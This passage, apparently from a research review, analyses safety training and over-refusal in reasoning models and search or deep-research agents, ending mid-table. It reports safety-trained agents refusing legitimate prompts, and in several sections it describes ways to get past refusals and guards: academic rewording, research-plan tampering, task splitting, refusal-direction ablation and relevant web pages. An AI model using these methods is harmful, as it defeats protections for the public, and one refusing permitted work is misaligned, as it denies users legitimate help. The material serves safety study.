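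When Peng and colleagues used openings with safe reasoning rather than unsafe reasoning, the model did worse than with no opening at all, apparently because it could earn the reward by following the text it was given. Giving every harmful prompt an unsafe opening worked less well than giving one to half of them, because the model got no practice at starting safely by itself.

Zhang and colleagues argue that text from another model doesn't match the mistakes a model makes on its own. Their method, Self-ReSET, therefore collects the model's own failures. A guard model checks the reasoning token by token during training. When it labels two tokens in a row unsafe, the program stores the reasoning up to and including the first of them. Later rollouts start from these fragments. New fragments replace the oldest ones, so the collection keeps up with the model as it changes.

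The table shows the percentage of safe answers on WildJailbreak, with no flawed reasoning inserted at test time:

| Study | Model | Before training | DAPO | RECAP | Self-ReSET |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | DeepSeek-distilled Llama-8B | 24.4 | 72.9 | 88.8 | – |
| | Qwen3-4B | – | 80.7 | 90.7 | – |
| Zhang and colleagues | DeepSeek-distilled Llama-8B | 48.8 | 87.8 | 93.0 | 94.6 |
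| | DeepSeek-distilled Qwen-7B | 48.1 | 70.5 | 74.9 | 91.3 |
| | Qwen3-8B | 56.0 | 82.8 | 80.2 | 95.1 |

Both studies find that recovery training can improve on ordinary DAPO, but their results for RECAP on Qwen3 models differ. RECAP gains about 10 points on Qwen3-4B in Peng and colleagues' tests but loses 2.6 points on Qwen3-8B in Zhang and colleagues'. Zhang and colleagues suggest that stronger reasoning models benefit less from fixed openings. The difference could also come from the training data or settings, since each group had more reason to tune its own method carefully.

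In Peng and colleagues' tests, RECAP also corrected the over-refusal that DAPO caused in the Llama model. The model scored 90.4 on XSTest before training, 78.0 after DAPO and 91.9 after RECAP. Both methods used the same training prompts, so the overly cautious openings may have helped the model learn more from the legitimate requests.

Models can still fail to recover when the flawed reasoning is hard to recognise. Zhang and colleagues tested two models with H-CoT, an attack that gradually works a harmful aim into reasonable-looking steps. Self-ReSET raised the share of safe answers from 0% to 23.5% for the Qwen model and 37% for the Llama model, compared with 2.0% and 10.5% for RECAP.

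### Turning failed attempts into refusals

A reward for refusing has no effect on a model that never refuses, because no rollout earns it. In *Knowing When to Quit*, Guan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) address this by writing the missing refusals themselves. Their tasks are number puzzles that may be too hard for the model, not harmful requests.

Their reward is 1 for a correct solution, 0 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong solution. For every wrong rollout, the program creates a copy that keeps the reasoning but replaces the final answer with a refusal and a short summary of what the model tried. The copy earns 0 and joins the original in the training batch.

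This lets the model learn from a group that would otherwise give no training signal. Five wrong solutions all earn −1, so their advantages are zero. Adding five copies of a refusal, each earning 0, gives a mean reward of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Each wrong solution then has an advantage of −1, and each refusal has an advantage of +1.

The copies can make refusals more likely on solvable puzzles too, although solving the puzzle is still the best outcome. With one correct solution, four wrong ones and four copies, the correct solution has an advantage of +2.0, each wrong one −1.0 and each copy +0.5.

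For Qwen3-8B, the copies reduced the share of failures that were wrong solutions instead of refusals from 99% with the reward alone to 7%. Accuracy with the copies was slightly higher than before training (61.0% compared with 59.7%). The larger Qwen3-14B learned to refuse fairly well from the reward alone, though 23% of its failures were still wrong solutions. The copies lowered this to 1%. A reward may therefore be enough when a model already refuses occasionally.

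The training also changed how the models handled Sudoku puzzles, which it didn't include. Qwen3-8B refused 36.6% of them instead of 10.6%, while its accuracy barely changed. Qwen3-14B's accuracy fell by 5.9 points. After supervised training on correct solutions and refusals, both models refused at least 90% of the Sudoku puzzles and solved none.

### Which methods have reached search agents

Zhan and colleagues tested mixed safety data on search-trained agents, using both PPO and GRPO. The experiments with Beacon, RECAP and Self-ReSET used reasoning models without search. Agarwal and colleagues trained agents with many kinds of tools, and Guan and colleagues trained puzzle solvers. Results from these other studies may not carry over directly to search agents, which can do harm through their queries as well as their answers.

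A developer could easily add a refusal action by giving the agent a third marker, alongside those for queries and answers, that ends the rollout. The format reward would have to accept this marker, and the agent would need to be able to use it after a search as well as before one, so that it can still refuse when a user makes it search first.

Recovery training would suit that situation well. A rollout could start just after the agent has made a harmful search and received the results, with a reward for stopping or changing course. SafeSearch's query judge could find suitable starting points in the agent's own rollouts, much as Self-ReSET's guard model does for reasoning. The update should exclude the harmful query, because otherwise rewarding a successful recovery would also make the agent more likely to write that query.

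Refusal copies need a similar change. Guan and colleagues keep everything before the final answer, which in a search agent would include any harmful queries. GRPO would then give those queries the same positive advantage as the refusal, so the agent could learn to search for harmful material before declining. Cutting the rollout before its first harmful query and placing the refusal there would avoid this.

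## What safety training costs in accuracy, helpfulness and search use

In tests by Zhan and colleagues, the safety reward in SafeSearch caused little or no loss of accuracy on trivia questions, and Yang and colleagues report much the same for their internal penalty. The clearest drawback is that the SafeSearch agent refuses more legitimate requests. The accuracy tests use only harmless trivia, so how much accuracy the agent loses on sensitive but legitimate research is unknown.

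### Accuracy on trivia

Zhan and colleagues measure exact match on 500 questions from TriviaQA, 500 from HotpotQA and all 125 from Bamboogle, a collection of questions that Google fails to answer correctly. The agents train on other questions from TriviaQA and HotpotQA but none from Bamboogle. The table gives exact match in percent, averaged over three runs. The last column compares SafeSearch with utility-only training.

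| Agent | Questions | Untrained | Utility-only | SafeSearch | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, PPO | HotpotQA | 22.5 | 34.7 | 33.4 | −1.3 |
| | Bamboogle | 19.5 | 28.5 | 29.9 | +1.4 |
| 7B, PPO | TriviaQA | 45.5 | 54.9 | 54.9 | 0.0 |
| | HotpotQA | 28.1 | 38.3 | 39.8 | +1.5 |
| | Bamboogle | 30.7 | 38.7 | 40.8 | +2.1 |
| 7B, GRPO | TriviaQA | 45.5 | 54.7 | 53.7 | −1.0 |
| | HotpotQA | 28.1 | 39.7 | 40.1 | +0.4 |
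| | Bamboogle | 30.7 | 41.3 | 42.1 | +0.8 |

Only the HotpotQA changes under PPO clearly exceed the variation across three runs. The 3-billion-parameter agent loses 1.3 points (standard deviations of 0.8 and 0.5), and the 7-billion-parameter agent gains 1.5 (standard deviations of 0.4 and 0.9). The 1.0-point loss on TriviaQA under GRPO is no larger than the utility-only agent's standard deviation.

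The Bamboogle results are weak evidence for Zhan and colleagues' view that SafeSearch generalises better to new questions. The 2.1-point gain under PPO is smaller than the SafeSearch agent's standard deviation of 2.9, and the 0.8-point gain under GRPO is one question out of 125.

The standard deviations also leave out the uncertainty from testing on so few questions. Suppose one agent is right and the other wrong on 15% of the questions. The standard error of the difference between their scores is then about 1.7 points on a set of 500 questions (√(0.15/500)) and 3.5 points on Bamboogle, so a real loss of two or three points could easily go unnoticed. But search training raised these scores by 8 to 12 points, so SafeSearch clearly keeps most of the gain.

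This is expected, because refusing a trivia question earns no reward. A more cautious safety reward may reduce accuracy more. The 7-billion-parameter agent trained with a flat score for safe answers and no query reward gets 32.3% on Bamboogle, compared with 38.7% after utility-only training. The difference is eight questions, so it needs a larger test, but an agent that learned to refuse bluntly and rarely search on harmful requests may plausibly also give up more easily on hard questions.

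Shen and colleagues got less consistent results from their own training runs:

| Model | Agent | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | Bamboogle | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Untrained | 38.2 | 24.6 | 22.4 | 28.4 |
| | Utility-only | 48.4 | 29.2 | 24.8 | 34.1 |
| | SafeSearch | 45.0 | 29.6 | 24.8 | 33.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Untrained | 41.8 | 22.2 | 26.4 | 30.1 |
| | Utility-only | 44.0 | 23.8 | 25.6 | 31.1 |
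| | SafeSearch | 51.8 | 20.2 | 21.6 | 31.2 |

With Qwen, the safety reward lowers the TriviaQA score by 3.4 points, a third of the gain from search training. With Llama, it seems to raise the TriviaQA score by 7.8 points and lower scores on the other sets by 3.6 and 4.0. There is no obvious reason a safety reward would improve trivia answers that much, so these changes probably reflect differences between training runs. Llama also had little gain from search training to lose, since the plain model averages 33.7 without any search, more than either trained agent.

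Shen and colleagues propose training the model without reinforcement learning, first to imitate example searches and then to prefer a safe action over a risky one at individual steps. The resulting agents average 35.3 with Qwen and 34.1 with Llama, slightly above the utility-only agents, and are also safer than the SafeSearch agents. With imitation alone, harmful rates were also low, but accuracy dropped.

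### Helpfulness on harmful requests

SafeSearch does seem to make safe answers less helpful on WildTeaming, the collection of disguised harmful requests. The average helpfulness of the 7-billion-parameter agent's safe answers falls from 2.88 after utility-only training to 2.16 with SafeSearch, where 3 means a partial answer or useful alternative and 2 means safety education only. The smaller agent's score falls from 2.87 to 2.51, and the GRPO agent's from 2.53 to 2.23.

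However, these averages cover different prompts. The utility-only agent answers only about 64 of the 500 WildTeaming prompts safely (12.7%), while the SafeSearch agent answers about 490 safely. If the SafeSearch agent also scored 2.88 on those 64 prompts, and 2.05 on the others it answered safely, where the utility-only agent gave harmful answers, its average would still be 2.16. The fall could therefore come entirely from prompts that are hard to answer both safely and usefully. Comparing the agents only on prompts that both answer safely would settle this.

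On the other two sets, SafeSearch appears to make safe answers more helpful, but this depends on the judge. The table gives the scores of the 7-billion-parameter PPO agents:

| Judge | Agent | RRB | StrongREJECT | WildTeaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Utility-only | 2.55 | 2.24 | 2.88 |
| | SafeSearch | 2.69 | 2.65 | 2.16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Utility-only | 2.38 | 2.04 | 2.69 |
| | SafeSearch | 2.27 | 2.04 | 2.46 |

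With Claude as the judge, the gain on StrongREJECT disappears and the gain on RRB becomes a small loss. Claude may have judged the SafeSearch agent from the earlier version of the study, but that doesn't explain the difference between the judges, because GPT-OSS-20B also scored the earlier agent above the utility-only agent on both sets.

GPT-OSS-20B both supplies the training reward and grades the answers, so the agent may have learned to write the kind of answer that this judge scores highly. The two judges also classify different answers as safe, so their averages cover different sets of answers. Neither judge is very reliable on helpfulness, as their rank correlations with human scores are only 0.50 and 0.55. Testing whether SafeSearch makes safe answers more helpful would require human raters to compare the agents' answers directly. The accuracy results don't depend on a judge because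 they are scored by exact match.

### Legitimate requests that sound harmful

The drawback is clearer on OR-Bench, where the SafeSearch agent refuses 12.1% of the legitimate prompts (about 36 of 300) and the utility-only agent refuses 1.0% (about 3). Claude Sonnet 4 identified the refusals, so this result doesn't depend on the judge that supplied the reward.

Zhan and colleagues point out that 12.1% is lower than the rates reported for some other models, such as more than 40% for the Qwen1.5 series and more than 90% for Claude 3. Those models are older and had different safety training. A comparison with the same agent without the safety reward would matter more to a developer deciding whether to add it.

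They also argue that some of the refusals are reasonable responses to ambiguous requests. In their example, a user asks for harmless compounds that look dangerous when mixed, for a YouTube video. The agent declines to provide information on imitating dangerous reactions and says it will offer safe alternatives instead. The reply has some value, but Claude's label of refusal seems fair because the user had already asked for harmless compounds.

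The training judge, GPT-OSS-20B, may contribute to this caution. It labels 9.7% of the utility-only agent's answers to these legitimate prompts unsafe. Some of those answers may be harmful, but the judge also has instructions to choose "unsafe" when in doubt. If it labels borderline answers unsafe during training, the agent learns to avoid answers that would have been acceptable.

OR-Bench could also miss over-refusal of harmless role-play. SafeSearch trains on WildTeaming requests, so an agent might learn to treat role-play itself as a sign of harm and refuse a novelist who asks for a scene about a burglar. This would lower the harmful rate on WildTeaming's test prompts but might hardly change the refusal rate on direct questions like those in OR-Bench.

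Safety training also makes agents search less on harmful requests. Zhan and colleagues found lower search rates in their tests, and Shen and colleagues report that their SafeSearch agent takes 2.9 to 3.6 steps on average, compared with 4.9 to 5.0 for the utility-only agent. The user loses nothing if the request is harmful. But if an agent also skipped searching on a legitimate question about a recent poisoning case, its answer from memory may be out of date. Such an answer wouldn't count as a refusal and might still get a high helpfulness score. Neither group reports how often its safety-trained agents search on legitimate sensitive requests.

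A better test would use sensitive questions with known answers, such as which nerve agent a cult released in the Tokyo subway in 1995 (sarin). Exact match could then score the answers, and the rollouts would show whether the agent refused and whether it searched.

### Rewarding answers to sensitive requests

*Mitigating the Safety-Utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) directly rewards answers to sensitive but legitimate requests, to limit over-refusal. Its reasoning models can look up safety rules through a tool. A safe response to a harmful prompt earns 1.5. A safe response to a sensitive but legitimate prompt earns 0.5, plus 1.0 if it complies with the request, so a needless refusal earns 0.5 and a safe answer earns 1.5. SafeSearch has no reward for complying with such requests.

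The models first imitate examples from a larger model and then go through reinforcement learning. For Qwen3-8B, over-refusal rises sharply during imitation and falls again during reinforcement learning:

| Stage | Safe on harmful prompts | Refusals on OR-Bench-Hard | Average refusals on four other sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 68.9% | 15.1% | 2.6% |
| After imitation | 97.2% | 43.8% | 7.8% |
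| After reinforcement learning | 99.0% | 5.2% | 4.1% |

Wang and colleagues report that average over-refusal fell slightly, from 5.07% to 4.33%. All of that improvement comes from OR-Bench-Hard, which is from the same project as their sensitive training prompts. On each of the four other sets of harmless prompts, the final model refuses slightly more often than the original. These increases are small compared with the 30-point gain in safety. As in SafeSearch, though, a single model, Qwen3Guard, both supplies the main rewards and grades the results.

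The models also learned to look up the rules too often. Wang and colleagues countered this by giving more weight to whichever behaviour is rarer in a group of rollouts. If six of eight rollouts use the tool and two don't, the simplest version of their formula multiplies the advantages of the six by 0.67 and those of the two by 2. The same correction might keep a safety-trained agent from drifting towards always or never searching.

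In *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, Kim and Kumar (2026) reward a model's reasoning as well as its answer. They argue that safety-trained models often refuse by reflex, and that a model could better tell harmful requests from harmless ones if it thought through the harmful interpretation first. On a harmful prompt, their 1.5-billion-parameter model earns up to 0.3 for harmful content in its reasoning and up to 1 for a safe final answer. On a harmless prompt, it earns a reward for helpfulness.

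Adding the two rewards into one score for the whole response made the reasoning increasingly harmful, even on harmless prompts, and made answers to those prompts less helpful. Training became stable when Kim and Kumar calculated separate advantages for the reasoning and the answer, and updated the model only on rollouts whose answer advantage wasn't zero.

The final model has a combined score of 0.930 for safety and compliance, compared with 0.892 for a model trained only on the safety of its answers. Safety here is the share of attacks the model resists, and compliance is the share of harmless prompts it doesn't refuse, averaged over XSTest, Fortress and FalseReject. The combined score is their quadratic mean:

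$$\sqrt{\frac{\text{safety}^2+\text{compliance}^2}{2}}$$

This score is a poor measure of over-refusal. A model that refused everything would still score 0.71, with a safety of 1 and a compliance of 0. The rise from 0.892 to 0.930 alone doesn't show how much of the gain came from refusing fewer harmless prompts.

The method would also be risky in a search agent, which writes its queries in the middle of its reasoning. Rewarding harmful reasoning could end up rewarding harmful queries, which the agent would send to a search engine. A developer would have to separate the queries from the rest of the reasoning and reward only the safe queries.

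### Abstaining for lack of evidence

A search agent can also abstain because it hasn't found enough evidence. Some studies call this refusal too, but it has a different purpose from refusing a harmful request. Chandradevan and colleagues ran each question twice, once with the relevant passages in the index and once without them. An ideal agent answers only when the passages are present. It would refuse a request for bomb-making instructions whether or not the index contains them, though refusing matters more when it does.

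Search access can undermine abstention much as it undermines refusal. *HopRefusalBench* (2026) tests models on unanswerable questions that require several steps of reasoning. Depending on the model, adding search reversed 20.4% to 67.3% of the correct abstentions made without it, but corrected only 4.2% to 16.9% of the failures.

Training can restore abstention at a modest cost in accuracy. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, trained Qwen2.5-7B search agents with GRPO and a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and an adjustable amount for abstaining:

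$$r_{\text{abstain}}=1-p^{\gamma}-P$$

Here p is the estimated chance that an ordinary search agent answers the question correctly, with a minimum of 0.05. The correction P lowers the reward when the agent abstains more than expected across a batch of questions, and raises it when the agent abstains less. The courage factor, γ, controls how readily the agent attempts an answer. If P is zero and γ is 1, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when the chance of success is above 50%. Reducing γ to 0.2 lowers that threshold to about 25%.

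The table gives averages over three sets of questions, for agents that had first imitated 5,000 example searches from a stronger model:

| Reward for abstaining | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.2% | 1.2% | 43.6% |
| Flat 0.2 | 48.8% | 23.9% | 27.3% |
| Adjusted to the question, γ = 0.2 | 52.9% | 19.2% | 27.9% |

With the adjusted reward, the agent gives about 16 fewer wrong answers and 2 fewer correct ones per hundred questions. The flat reward removes about as many wrong answers but also 6 correct ones. For most research, the adjusted reward is a good tradeoff, because a user can look elsewhere after "not enough information" but may not notice a wrong answer. Exact match alone would show only the 2-point drop in correct answers.

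Without the initial imitation stage, a flat reward of 0.05 for abstaining made the agent abstain on 99.9% of questions. GRPO's scaling could explain this, because one abstention among four wrong answers gets an advantage of +2.0 whether the reward is 0.05 or 0.5. SafeSearch avoids this problem because it rewards refusal only on harmful requests. A developer who also wanted the agent to abstain on trivia would have to set that reward much more carefully.

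Chandradevan and colleagues' search tool returns a message when it finds nothing reliable, which can also encourage some models to abstain, but the tool first has to detect that the search failed. A strict judge model triggered the message on 61% of the unanswerable Natural Questions items and 71% of the unanswerable HotpotQA items, but also on 28% and 36% of the answerable ones. An agent that follows the message on an answerable question fails to answer it.

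A model can give fewer wrong answers because it runs out of searches before finishing, even if it doesn't abstain more often. In *HopRefusalBench*, GPT-5.4 has a hallucination rate of 72.7% and almost never runs out of searches. Qwen3.6-27B has a hallucination rate of only 26.1%, but it runs out of searches 54.8% of the time. Studies of abstention therefore need to count unfinished attempts separately from abstentions.

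Combining rewards for abstaining and for refusing could teach an agent to answer harmful requests the way it answers hard trivia questions, with "I found no reliable information." SafeSearch's judge would probably score this reply like a bare refusal, since it is safe. The agent would then appear safe in tests on an old copy of Wikipedia, which has few detailed instructions for crimes, but might comply on the open web once it found them. Requiring the agent to state why it is declining, and rewarding only the correct reason, would make this failure easier to detect. *HopRefusalBench* already checks the stated reason on unanswerable questions, and the models it tests identify the right one in 84.7% to 98.4% of the cases where they decline.

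## Whether the findings carry over to deep-research agents

Most of the agents described so far give short answers after a few searches. No published experiment seems to have measured the effect of adding a safety reward to an agent that writes long research reports. Deep-research systems also answer many requests that their underlying models refuse. But most of the evidence for this comes from models with unchanged weights, which suggests that the cause is the system's design rather than the reward.

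### What changes when the output is a report

Unlike a trivia question, a report comparing carbon capture technologies has no reference answer, so developers grade reports with an LLM judge, often using a rubric (a list of criteria). If the rubric covers only quality, a refusal fails nearly every criterion, while a thorough report on a harmful topic can meet them all.

Adding safety to the reward as one more criterion may not be enough. *Deep Research with Open-Domain Evaluation and Multi-Stage Guardrails for Safety* (Huang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) scores reports from 1 to 5 on coherence, credibility, safety, depth and breadth, and averages the five scores, though only for evaluation. If the average were used as a training reward, a dangerous report that scores 1 for safety and 5 for everything else would earn more (4.2) than a safe report that scores 4 throughout (4.0). Multiplying safety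 by helpfulness, as OpenAI does in safe-completion training, avoids this problem.

A deep-research agent also reads far more text from the open web. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-Researcher* (2025) describes an agent that averages 23 reasoning steps and explores over 200 web addresses per task. Over that many steps, searches that each look harmless can add up to a harmful report. For example, a user who wants to obtain amphetamines might ask which symptoms to describe to a doctor. Searches for diagnostic criteria, assessment methods and drug names are all ordinary medical research, but a report that combines the results can show the user how to deceive the doctor.

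### Requests that the underlying models refuse

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), a different team from Beacon's developers, made that request in *Deep Research Agents Bring Deeper Harm*. They gave several models 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, first directly and then through WebThinker, an open-source deep-research system. They counted the responses that contained no standard refusal phrase, and separately had an LLM judge whether the model had complied.

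| Model | No refusal phrase, model alone | No refusal phrase, deep research | Complied (judge), model alone | Complied (judge), deep research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 7% | 49% | 0% | 42% |
| Qwen3-32B | 10% | 55% | 1% | 20% |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 2% | 73% | 1% | 43% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 16% | 77% | 1% | 10% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7% | 87% | 0% | 32% |

Both measures rise for every model, but the two increases differ in size. The phrase count is less reliable. Its list includes "I must" and "harm reduction", which could easily appear in a harmful report, and it counts a useless response without any of the phrases as a successful attack. However, the judge may be too lenient. It counted 36% of responses as successful attacks in a comparison where human experts counted 54%.

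Chen and colleagues also developed a score for how useful a report would be to someone with harmful intentions:

$$\text{DeepREJECT}=R\cdot W\cdot\frac{K+F}{2}$$

R is 0 for a refusal and 1 otherwise, W is the danger of the request from 0 to 5, K is the value of the knowledge in the report, and F is how far the report fulfils the user's intent. K and F run from 0 to 1. A report with K = 0.8 and F = 0.6 on a request of danger 3 would score 2.1. QwQ-32B averages 0.01 alone and 2.31 in WebThinker. Human experts gave the WebThinker reports an average of 2.12, and their scores correlated with the automatic ones at 0.65.

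The size of the effect depends on the system and the model. In MiroFlow, another open-source system, QwQ-32B complied with 16% of the same requests instead of 42%. The newer GPT-5.4 complied with none of them on its own and 10% in WebThinker. Its DeepREJECT score, which measures potential harm, rose only from 1.69 to 1.99, so most of the measured potential harm was present without the deep-research system.

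Chen and colleagues then tried two kinds of attack. Rewording requests as academic research raised QwQ-32B's compliance in WebThinker from 42% to 95%. Tampering with the agent's research plan made no difference in WebThinker but raised compliance in MiroFlow from 16% to 65%.

### Roles, steps and the refusal probe

A deep-research system gives its model roles, such as planner, web explorer and writing assistant, and a separate task for each. To find out what weakens refusal, Chen and colleagues added parts of WebThinker to QwQ-32B one at a time:

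| Setting | Complied (judge) | DeepREJECT |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 7% | 0.01 |
| With a role prompt | 16% | 1.70 |
| With a role prompt and web access | 19% | 1.99 |
| With a role prompt, web access and long examples | 23% | 1.96 |
| Full WebThinker system | 42% | 2.31 |

The judge's rate for the model alone is 7% here but 0% in the main comparison, so small differences in this table may not mean much. The largest increase, 19 points, comes with the full multi-step system. Web access adds only 3 points, and removing it from the full system leaves compliance similar but lowers DeepREJECT from 2.31 to 1.71. Retrieval seems to make these reports more detailed without making the model much more likely to write them.

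In another test, adding a role to the original harmful question raised the rate of non-refusal from 10% to between 13% and 22%. Replacing the question with tasks that the system had derived from it raised the rate to between 51% and 76%. This shows how splitting up a request can bypass refusal, but not every task was necessarily harmful. The model may have no reason to refuse to edit a paragraph or list search topics.

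Chen and colleagues looked for the same change inside the model with two linear probes, one trained to detect refusal and the other harmful content. The refusal probe measures how far an activation x lies from the boundary between refusing and not refusing:

$$\text{distance}=\frac{w\cdot x+b}{\lVert w\rVert}$$

Here w and b are the probe's learned parameters, and a positive distance means refusal. Direct harmful requests fall mostly on the refusal side. Role prompts move them slightly towards the boundary, and role-specific tasks move them across it. During the research, the harmfulness probe classifies the web explorer's material as neutral and the research assistant's as borderline. By the writing stage it classifies the material as clearly harmful, but the refusal probe's result stays on the non-refusal side.

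This agrees with the evidence that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately. But the refusal probe was trained on chat requests, which a model either refuses or answers, so it might classify any editing task as non-refusal, even when the report is harmless. Running harmless research requests through the same stages would show how much of the shift is specific to harmful ones.

Chen and colleagues also subtracted the refusal direction from the model's activations, which raised compliance from 8% to 32%. They conclude that the direction helps cause the failure. The experiment shows that the direction affects refusal, but not that roles weaken refusal by suppressing the direction. A better test would be to restore the direction in the full system and check whether refusals return. The 8% baseline is also puzzling, because they describe the setup as WebThinker with QwQ-32B, which complies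 with 42% of requests elsewhere in the study.

### Design or reinforcement learning

The main comparison uses the same weights with and without the deep-research system, so it measures the effect of the system's design. QwQ-32B is unchanged in WebThinker, so reinforcement learning on search can't explain why it complies more often there.

Chen and colleagues also tested two models that they label as enhanced by reinforcement learning, WebThinker-32B and DeepResearcher-7B. Comparing each with an untrained model of the same size, in the same system, gives a rough idea of what training adds:

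| Model in the deep-research system | Complied, StrongREJECT | Complied, JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 42% | 35% |
| WebThinker-32B | 63% | 56% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 32% | 24% |
| DeepResearcher-7B | 22% | 15% |

If each trained model started from the model it is paired with here, training made one 21 points less safe and the other 9 or 10 points safer. These results are too inconsistent to show that reinforcement learning generally weakens refusal in deep-research agents. The two models may also differ in training data and algorithms.

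Newer evidence on design is also mixed. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (Lee, Sriram and Erichson, October 2026) tested unchanged GPT models in five scientific agent systems with 50 harmful chemistry requests. The DrugAgent system raised GPT-5.2's rate of harmful compliance from 2% to 72%, while STELLA left it at 2%. None of the five systems raised GPT-6-Luna's rate when the requests were direct. But under an attack that adapts to the model's replies, its rate rose from 2% on its own to between 8% and 30% in the five systems. A newer model in an agent system may therefore stay safe with direct requests but still become easier to attack.

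### How relevant web pages raise harmful compliance

The content of web pages can also weaken refusal, even when the pages argue against the harmful act. *Relevance as a Vulnerability* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, May 2026) paired 320 harmful requests with 1,405 real web pages and tested eight open models. GPT-4o scored the responses from 1 (safe refusal) to 5 (full harmful compliance).

| Condition | Average harmfulness |
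|---|---|
| No web page | 1.80 |
| Irrelevant page, fetched with a tool | 1.72 |
| Relevant page that discourages the act | 2.25 |
| Relevant page that directly helps with it | 2.91 |
| All relevant pages, fetched with a tool | 2.66 |
| Same pages, pasted into the prompt | 2.47 |
| Same pages, fetched before the harmful request | 2.44 |

Irrelevant pages have almost no effect, so the increase doesn't come from tool use or additional text alone. Nawal and colleagues suggest that a relevant page activates what the model already knows about the topic. In one case, a model that had refused a request outright wrote a detailed threat after reading a page on evacuating a building during a bomb threat. The harmful details in such responses often weren't on the page, and hiding the topic's keywords restored refusal.

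Nawal and colleagues found that a model complies more with a harmful request when it fetches a page in response to that request than when it fetched the page earlier for a harmless reason. They call this commitment bias. A deep-research agent could be especially prone to it because it may take dozens of steps before writing. But Nawal and colleagues tested only one supplied page at a time, and Yu and colleagues found that the first document causes most of the drop in refusals, so the effect may not keep growing as an agent reads more pages.

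This result means that source filters offer only limited protection. Llama-Guard-3, a safety classifier, flagged only 39% of the pages that directly help with harm and 19% of those that discourage it. When pages were replaced with summaries, as some deep-research agents do, harmfulness was still 0.58 points higher than with no page. Pages that discourage harm had a much smaller effect on several commercial models, at 0.07 to 0.09 points for GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet, but the effect reached 0.61 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

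### Guardrails at each stage

A developer can check a deep-research agent's work at each stage instead of retraining the agent. DeepResearchGuard, by Huang and colleagues, uses a separate model to check the user's request, the research plan, the sources and the finished report. For the request, plan and report, this guard rates any problem from 1 to 3. A rating of 3 stops the process or, for a plan, may lead to a new plan. At lower ratings, the guard rewrites the material. It refers cases to a person when its confidence is low.

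Huang and colleagues report that the guards raise the defence success rate by an average of 16.53 percentage points across five models, with over-refusal at about 6%. Over-refusal fell for four of the models but rose from 4.0% to 6.0% for GPT-4o. A guard that only blocked requests couldn't reduce over-refusal, so the rewriting probably helps.

Huang and colleagues seem to have calculated both defence success and over-refusal as percentages of all 828 requests in the benchmark, rather than of the harmful and harmless requests separately. Nearly all the published rates match whole counts out of about 830. Dividing by all the requests would understate both rates. If 30% of the requests were harmless, for example, an over-refusal rate of 6% would mean that the system refused 20% of the harmless requests. Some of the requests are also malformed or oversized rather than harmful.

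Adding the guards one at a time to a system based on o4-mini shows that the first check contributes the most:

| Guards | Defence success | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.4% | 13.7% |
| Request | 45.1% | 6.4% |
| Request and plan | 48.4% | 6.5% |
| Request, plan and sources | 50.1% | 6.8% |
| All four | 53.7% | 6.5% |

The request check provides 12.7 of the 21.3 points gained, and the source check only 1.7. This fits Zhan and colleagues' finding that filtering a search agent's queries or documents does little. The source check is also the least accurate stage. It detects malicious sources in only 12% to 35% of cases, depending on the model. Using GPT-5 as the guard instead of o4-mini raises defence success to 62.5%, which is about as much as the last three checks add combined.

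A request check is vulnerable to users who disguise their requests. When Nawal and colleagues gave Llama-Guard-3 both the request and the page, it blocked 86% of harmful pairs. With a neutral request to summarise the same pages, it blocked only 35%. The academic rewording that worked well for Chen and colleagues might also get past a request check.

Chen and colleagues' own defence applies their harmfulness probe after every stage and stops the research after six warnings. It lowered compliance from 42% to 5% on StrongREJECT and from 35% to 4% on JailbreakBench. However, the probe's training data included prompts from both collections, so the probe may do less well on new requests. Chen and colleagues warn that the defence could also stop legitimate research.

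No study has compared guardrails with safety training on the same deep-research agent. Guardrails work with models that a developer can't retrain, but they add model calls to every report and don't make the agent itself less likely to comply with harmful requests. Training could do that, although Chen and colleagues' results suggest that refusals learned in ordinary chat may not carry over to the roles and tasks of a research agent. Safety training would probably have to use the full research system.

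### What developers disclose about training

OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI trained its deep-research model by reinforcement learning on browsing tasks, with another model grading its responses against reference answers or rubrics. OpenAI also trained it on safety datasets from its earlier o1 model and on new ones specific to browsing. The card's description of training doesn't give the share of safety data or a formula for a safety reward.

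The resulting model avoided unsafe content in 97% of standard tests, compared with 99% for o1 and 98% for GPT-4o. On StrongREJECT, it scored 93%, between GPT-4o's 89% and o1's 99%. It avoided over-refusal more often than either, at 86% compared with 79% for o1 and 71% for GPT-4o. But the model started from an early version of o3, which isn't in these comparisons, so they can't show how browsing training affected refusal.

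OpenAI tested attacks that hide instructions in web pages, before and after it added safety measures. Text attacks succeeded 1.5% to 4.0% of the time before and at most 0.5% after. The measures include both safety training and restrictions on the system, so the training may account for only part of the drop.

Other developers write mainly about capability. Tongyi Lab's *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) describes an open agent that learns from synthetic research questions in several stages, ending with reinforcement learning. The report's design principles and its description of the earlier training data don't mention harmful requests or refusals. Training starts from a base model, so any refusal would have to come from the later stages.

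Moonshot AI describes outcome rewards for Kimi-Researcher and mentions no safety data or safety reward. In a correct rollout of T steps, step i earns

$$r_i=r\,\gamma^{\,T-i}$$

where r is the outcome reward and γ is below 1, so shorter rollouts earn more for their early steps. The product's rules provide some protection outside training, since Kimi's help page warns that it may stop serving requests that break them.

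All three technical accounts date from 2025 and may not describe how the companies train their current agents. Companies that haven't published a safety reward may still use one.

### How a safety reward could cover a whole report

Because there seem to be no direct tests, any design for a safety reward over a long report is an inference from shorter tasks. One option is to score the plan, the queries and the text separately:

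| Part | What the judge would need to read | What the reward would favour |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | the request and the plan | declining, or planning a safe alternative |
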